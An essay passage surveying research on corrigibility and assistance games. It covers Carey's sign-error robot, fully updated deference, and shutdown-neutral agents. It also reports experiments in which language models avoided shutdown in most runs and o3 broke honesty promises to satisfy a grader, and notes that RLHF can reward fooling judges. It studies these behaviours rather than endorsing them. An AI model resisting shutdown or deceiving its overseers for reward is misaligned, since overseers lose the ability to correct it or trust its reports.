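Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when the model is wrong. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54, and takes it whatever the human recommends. In 5 per cent of games the error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she does.

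Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying a shutdown order would forfeit a gain, and so it continues. The robot may correctly believe that θ is 1, but it uses the wrong formula to convert θ into value. Its model does not include the possibility that the formula is wrong, so it cannot treat anything the human does as evidence of the error. The off-switch theorem does not apply because it assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct.

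Carey then hard-wired the robot to obey the shutdown order. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores her. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a way to avoid the switch, it does so, and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down and produce nothing. Carey also tried a reward that exactly compensates the robot for what it gives up by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

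Carey chose the stakes so that the human would lose the game, and a smaller possible loss would leave her ahead. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the stakes, and a wrong prior would have the same effect. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a check in which the robot at first follows the human's recommendations, then defers to her permanently if its model has predicted them badly. This would catch some errors, but it would miss a robot whose software can't tell a good action from a bad one, because that robot would score its own predictions as perfect.

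### Fully updated deference

*The Off-Switch Game* ends with the caveat that, in its model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn more about U from them, and then decide whether to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raises a similar objection, which it calls fully updated deference.

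Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the question with a robot that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The robot starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. This suggests that blue paperclips are wrong, which leaves two theories. Suppose both are equally likely, and that making the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing then has an expected value of 0.5, and so does making half of each. If the robot lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want themselves, less efficiently, for a value of perhaps 0.7. So far the robot prefers to allow the shutdown, as Russell expects.

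But the robot can also keep the programmer away from the switch, find out which product people want, and then make it. That is worth 1 minus whatever is lost in finding out, which is more than 0.7 if the loss is below 0.3. Once the robot has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer to the programmer. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to protect itself while it is still unsure.

Giving the robot an uncertainty that no observation can resolve would not prevent this. The robot could then learn nothing about its goal from people's behaviour, even when they reached for the switch, so it would pursue the average of its theories as a fixed objective. The robot will defer only if it can learn about its goal from human decisions, and a capable robot can often get the same information without obeying.

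Defenders of Russell's approach reply that the robot may be right to refuse. If one of its theories of what people want is correct, and it will identify that theory and act on it better than they could, then shutting it down would make them worse off. If none of its theories is correct, the fault is in its prior, as it can be in Carey's games. This reply is right about the source of the problem, but accepting it means giving up a protection that many researchers hoped uncertainty would provide. They wanted a switch that would protect people if the designers got human values wrong, and the switch does not work in that case.

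### Russell's exchange with Yudkowsky

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the point in replies that Astral Codex Ten published with its explanation. Russell argued that the robot starts from weak assumptions and converges gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it still has something to learn. He said it could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. Yudkowsky replied that the robot would stop exploring while still uncertain, once it no longer expected to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, and that it could foresee reaching that point.

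Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the disputed option of continuing to observe. Observing is also an action, and people might object to it, for instance because the robot is blocking the train tracks. If the robot is not certain that they would allow it, it should announce the action and wait. If the action is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

This answer works only for a robot that thinks its continued operation might be bad for people, because waiting is strictly better only if U could be negative. The paperclip robot expects to find the right product in the end, so it gives its own survival a positive value under both of its remaining theories. It would be indifferent between waiting and acting if the human were perfectly rational, but if she might press the switch by mistake, it would rather keep her away from the switch. In the earlier example's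 terms, its confidence is 100 per cent, so its deference ends at *e* = 0.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much harm an imperfect prior would do. Russell argues that if the robot's values end up close enough to secure 99.9 per cent of what people could have had, people will still do far better than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky expects any rule anyone can now state to end up so far from human values that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about. Russell's argument about omitted variables gives Yudkowsky some support, since a small omission from an objective can cause a large loss. But that argument describes a machine that is sure the omitted variable has no value, whereas one that gave some probability to the variable being important would be careful with it.

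Russell's argument therefore works only if designers can write a prior that includes people's real values, or something nearly as good, and the robot keeps taking seriously the possibility that its plans are harmful. People must also be better judges of those plans than the robot is. Yudkowsky's objection holds only if the prior is badly wrong in a way that no evidence will correct, and the robot can foresee its later conclusions and keep people from using the switch in the meantime. Nobody has yet shown how to write the prior Russell needs, so his theorem is a poor reason to rely on the switch as a last resort. It better supports the more modest hope that a machine with broad uncertainty will accept correction early on, while people improve their account of what they value.

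### Obedience by other means

Critics who distrust the prior want shutdown to depend on something simpler. Carey proposes a module small enough for programmers to verify, which overrides the rest of the system when it receives a shutdown order. This requires that the rest of the system have no incentive to remove the module, and nobody has worked out how to ensure that.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out conditions under which obedience would be enough for a machine to benefit a human. The machine must shut down when she asks. It must keep her well enough informed that she asks whenever continuing would be worse for her than stopping. And it must never make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would leave her worse off than some neutral level. Such a machine benefits her because, whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks and it stops. On average,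 she therefore does at least as well as if it had always stopped, which never leaves her below the neutral level. The machine can obey without knowing her values, but it needs some grasp of them to judge whether she is well informed and whether stopping would hurt her.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest ranking the shutdown instruction above every other consideration, so that no gain on a task could compensate for ignoring it. The ranking would also have to cover attempts to prevent the instruction, because otherwise a robot could avoid being switched off, without disobeying, by making sure it never received the instruction.

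The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will try to stop anyone pressing the shutdown button, and one with the opposite preference will press it. Carissa Cullen and colleagues therefore trained simple agents to be neutral between longer and shorter runs. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutral agents give up reward. He describes a small game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both available coins, but a neutral agent presses it only some of the time. The loss has no upper limit, since the extra time could be worth any number of coins.

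Thorstad doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile, for a reason close to Russell's. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop, and a request to stop is evidence that carrying on is dangerous. A dog that would rather eat something it found may still drop it when told to. Anyone who predicts catastrophe must explain why a machine would be so confused about human wishes, or so indifferent to them, that it ignored an emphatic warning. Carey's sign error is one explanation, though nobody knows how likely such an error is.

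Tests on language models give some evidence that machines resist being switched off. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by adding an explanation of how to comply, so much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions. The results help show how common the problem is, but they don't test Russell's remedy, because none of the models was playing an assistance game.

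## From the essay to Human Compatible and to working systems

Russell expanded the essay's argument into a book for general readers, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which Viking published in October 2019. In both, he argues that a capable machine pursuing a fixed objective is dangerous because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), the book keeps much else from the essay, including the replies to Kevin Kelly and Andrew Ng, the machine that lets people switch it off, and the distinction between reward signals and rewards. The asteroid example also reappears, with the date changed to 2069.

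One of the objections to the essay was raised again in response to *Human Compatible*. In the book, Russell imagines a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. David Leslie, reviewing the book in *Nature*, could see no intelligence in such a machine, and Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgment. Rodney Brooks had earlier said much the same, and Russell's answer to him still applies, since a machine can understand what people object to without having the goal of avoiding it.

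*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles so that the machine's only objective is to realise human "preferences", where the 2017 version had "values". Russell had always used "values" to mean whatever people would prefer, so the new word mostly prevents the misunderstanding that the machine should work out what is morally right. In *If We Succeed*, he strictly defines a person's preferences as how that person would rank gambles between complete futures.

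The third principle changed more. The 2017 essay treated human behaviour as the machine's best evidence about what people want, which left room for information from elsewhere. The book rules that out by calling behaviour the "ultimate source" of information, though Russell counts a great deal as behaviour, including commands, permissions, failures to act, artefacts and social institutions.

The book also has a chapter on the misuse of AI, which covers surveillance, drones, forged videos, biased algorithms and lost jobs. *Book Review* found much of it alarmist in January 2020, before people could generate convincing videos from a written description. Assistance games don't prevent misuse, because a person who wants to do harm can build a different kind of machine. Russell imagines a "Dr. Evil" who removes the safeguards to take over the world but destroys it instead. The societies in Samuel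 Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune* ban intelligent machines altogether. Russell would prefer a less drastic solution but doesn't propose a way to enforce one.

He also worries about what safe machines would do to the people who rely on them. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, people have let machines run their civilisation and have grown feeble. A machine that served our long-term preferences might decline to help with some tasks so that we stayed able to do them ourselves. Russell fears that we would find this tiresome and build machines that help slightly more than would serve those preferences.

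### What behaviour can reveal

The essay had already named two difficulties with learning from people. The first is that they often act against their own preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs a model of how people think and where they go wrong.

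Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone cannot supply that model. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, with all its biases and mistakes, and its output is her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation:

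*p*(R) = π.

They then assume that the robot already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing left to observe. It still cannot recover R, because for every reward function, some planner would turn that function into π.

The usual model of human choice, based on exp(β × reward), has the same problem. If β and the reward both change sign, their product stays the same. An owner for whom coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, and who tends to choose what she likes (β = 1), picks coffee 73 per cent of the time. So does an owner for whom coffee is worth −1 and tea 0, and who tends to choose what she dislikes (β = −1). The robot can't tell these two owners apart, however long it watches them choose. It can learn that an owner likes coffee only if its designers have told it that β is positive.

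Scientists normally prefer the simpler of two rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The reversed explanation is about as short as the true one, since it only adds a couple of minus signs. Some absurd explanations may be even shorter, such as that the person wants nothing and simply follows π. Without further assumptions, the robot cannot rule out a reward function under which its plan is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake, whatever plan it chooses.

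The claim that absurd explanations are shorter is open to dispute, because the same reasoning would seem to imply that a preference for simplicity fails in physics too. A physicist could "explain" the universe with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet preferring simplicity still leads physicists to useful laws. If a person's real wants and habits are the most compact way to generate her behaviour, an explanation that merely lists the behaviour will be longer. But this argument doesn't rule out the reversed explanation. Physicists can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions, whereas a robot that acts on a reversed reward function gives people what they hate.

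Armstrong and Mindermann themselves offer a more useful reply. People constantly judge one another to be irrational, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions about how wants lead to actions. Designers could build those assumptions into the machine. It could not learn them by listening to people talk about their mistakes, because it would first have to assume that people usually mean what they say. Russell's plan survives their result, but his third principle needs the addition that some of the information must come from the designers.

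Designers must also decide which preferences the machine should consider possible. *Book Review* describes an example from the book in which a robot gathers excellent evidence that its owner values a paperclip at 80 cents, but she values it at 80 cents only at weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. The robot could not discover this if it had never considered the possibility, but if it considered every possibility, it would learn only what she wanted at eight minutes past midnight on one particular day, while standing in her bedroom. Russell concedes that there is "no working example" of a machine that solves this problem, but maintains that the general idea fits within current machine learning.

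Preferences also change with experience. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should act on the preferences a person has in 2022, those she will have in 2035, or some average of the two. The practical danger is that the machine will change her to make her easier to satisfy, as he thinks social media algorithms already do to their users.

### Serving more than one person

The essay's other difficulty is that a machine's actions usually affect many people, who want different things. Russell lists three problems with one obvious rule, maximising the sum of everyone's utility. All three are familiar to economists and philosophers.

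One difficulty is that different people's utilities have no common scale. For example, a robot might take Alice and Bob either to the beach, worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, or to a museum, worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The totals are equal. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten makes the museum win by 10 to 1, but Bob would behave exactly as before because the same actions would still be best for him. Watching how each of them behaves alone therefore can't show the robot how to scale their utilities against each other. Armstrong and Mindermann call this ambiguity unproblematic, which is right for one person, but with two people the choice of scale determines whose preference the robot satisfies.

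Another problem is that some people want others to suffer. If hurting Alice lowers her well-being by 2 and raises Bob's by 3, the total goes up. Russell cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that malicious preferences should not count at all. That handles the clear cases, but Russell's remaining problem, relative preferences, makes it hard to decide which preferences to exclude. Someone who wants the largest house in the street partly wants the neighbours to have smaller ones. Excluding every preference of this kind would discard much of what people care about, but if designers kept them all, the machine would sometimes help one person by holding another back.

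These are moral choices, and the principle that a machine should realise human preferences does not settle them. A proof about a game with one human also guarantees nothing for anyone else. Astral Codex Ten points out that even a machine that understands its owner perfectly needs further work before it will refuse the owner's order to commit murder.

### Can a neural network have this aim?

Russell also needs a way to build the machine. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that its outputs score better. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten put MIRI's doubt about this to Russell. MIRI saw no obvious place in the process to insert uncertainty about what people want, because nobody knows how to insert any specific concept.

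Russell answered that this is true only of systems built purely on deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with parts that people can program. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, already does this by using a neural network to guide a conventional search through possible moves. Yudkowsky accepted the point for simple goals in environments that the programmers fully understand. He said that in other environments, people can reward a machine for making a webcam image look a certain way, but nobody knows how to direct it at the actual paperclips.

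Russell predicted in *If We Succeed* that researchers would probably move back within a decade towards modular systems based on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw data. Four years later, the leading models are still large neural networks.

The two also argued about whether learning values is any improvement on writing them down, since someone must still write the rule for learning them. Russell compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a method and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. He argued that the objection would imply that computer science has never made progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning human preferences would be far simpler than the preferences themselves, but said that nobody has such a rule and that any version stated in English would be either too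 vague to mean anything or fatal.

Russell is right that the problem gets smaller, but his comparison with square roots is less reassuring about whether anyone can solve it. Anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but there is no comparable check on a machine's account of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a wrong account can fit everything people do.

### An assistant in Minecraft

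Laidlaw, Russell and six colleagues at Berkeley have since built a hybrid of the kind Russell described to Yudkowsky. Their assistance game is set in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person can see the plan. Both receive +1 for every correct change and −1 for every wrong one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals.

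A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Early in training, the assistant had no idea what the house looked like and placed most blocks wrongly, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks worked slightly better, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous because it would give the assistant a reason to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

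Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing from acting. One part of a neural network estimates which block belongs in each position, another predicts the person's next move, and a search like AlphaZero's uses both to plan. The researchers compared it with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, pairing each with a simulated builder:

| | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
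|---|---|---|
| Builder alone | 245 | – |
| Imitation | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with a human expert. The order varied, and they had a practice round first. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero had learned to take correction. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

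The assistants' performance depended heavily on the human model used in training, as the argument about irrational people would suggest. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real players badly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players from just eighteen recorded games.

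This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals, which many researchers had doubted. It does not answer Yudkowsky's objection about real paperclips. During training, a program could calculate the true reward exactly by comparing every block with the plan, but no such plan exists for what people want from life. The study also did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

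Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, again including Russell, proved bounds on how well two players can do while learning to cooperate. In each round of their assistance game, the human acts and then the assistant responds. The benchmark is the total reward from the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee an average reward that approaches at least 1 − 1/e of that benchmark, or about 63 per cent. Halving any remaining shortfall from that level takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in general, unless a widely held belief about which problems computers can solve quickly is wrong.

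Some of the assumptions differ greatly from Russell's original proposal. The human must also follow an algorithm, and the assistant sees the true reward after every round, whereas Russell's machine never observes it directly. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to the players' actions. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case Russell worries about, in which a machine gradually changes what its user wants.

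### How developers train leading models

Developers train leading models differently, first teaching a network to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare the model's answers, the developers fit a reward function to those judgments, and the model learns to score highly on it. This resembles Russell's third principle, because the information about preferences comes from human choices. But the model then optimises the fitted function much as a machine under the standard model would. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this training can reward the model for fooling the people who judge it, and does little to reward asking what a user meant.

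Developers also use automated graders, for instance to score computer code. Russell's distinction between the reward and the signal implies that a model may learn to pursue the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set these were reversed. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

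The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. More training had made the model more responsive to what the grader rewarded, though the size of the trend varied between tasks, and OpenAI did not release these versions. The researchers had to use invented documents because a model that seeks approval and a model that pursues its developers' goals behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. A machine trying to learn people's goals faces the same difficulty, because different goals can produce the same behaviour.

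OpenAI's stated aims have moved closer to Russell's. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says that models must understand human intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new guidance also covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone prefers. Russell would recognise the idea that an instruction is evidence. But OpenAI also sets firm boundaries that users cannot override, so the model's deference does not rest on uncertainty alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its examples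 are too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases. Describing good behaviour also does not show that training produces it, and o3 broke its promises even when it acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning.

Russell still wants to replace this kind of training. The Minecraft paper he co-wrote in 2025 proposes using assistance games instead of RLHF for language models, and repeats his hope from the book that they could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. In the proposed setup, one language model plays a person with a task, a second tries to help without being given the full description of the task, and a third, which has the full description, judges the result. The helper would benefit from asking questions, and it would gain less by fooling the simulated person, because the judge could still mark it down. But a helper trained this way might learn to do whatever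 earns a high score from the judge, as o3 did with its own grader.
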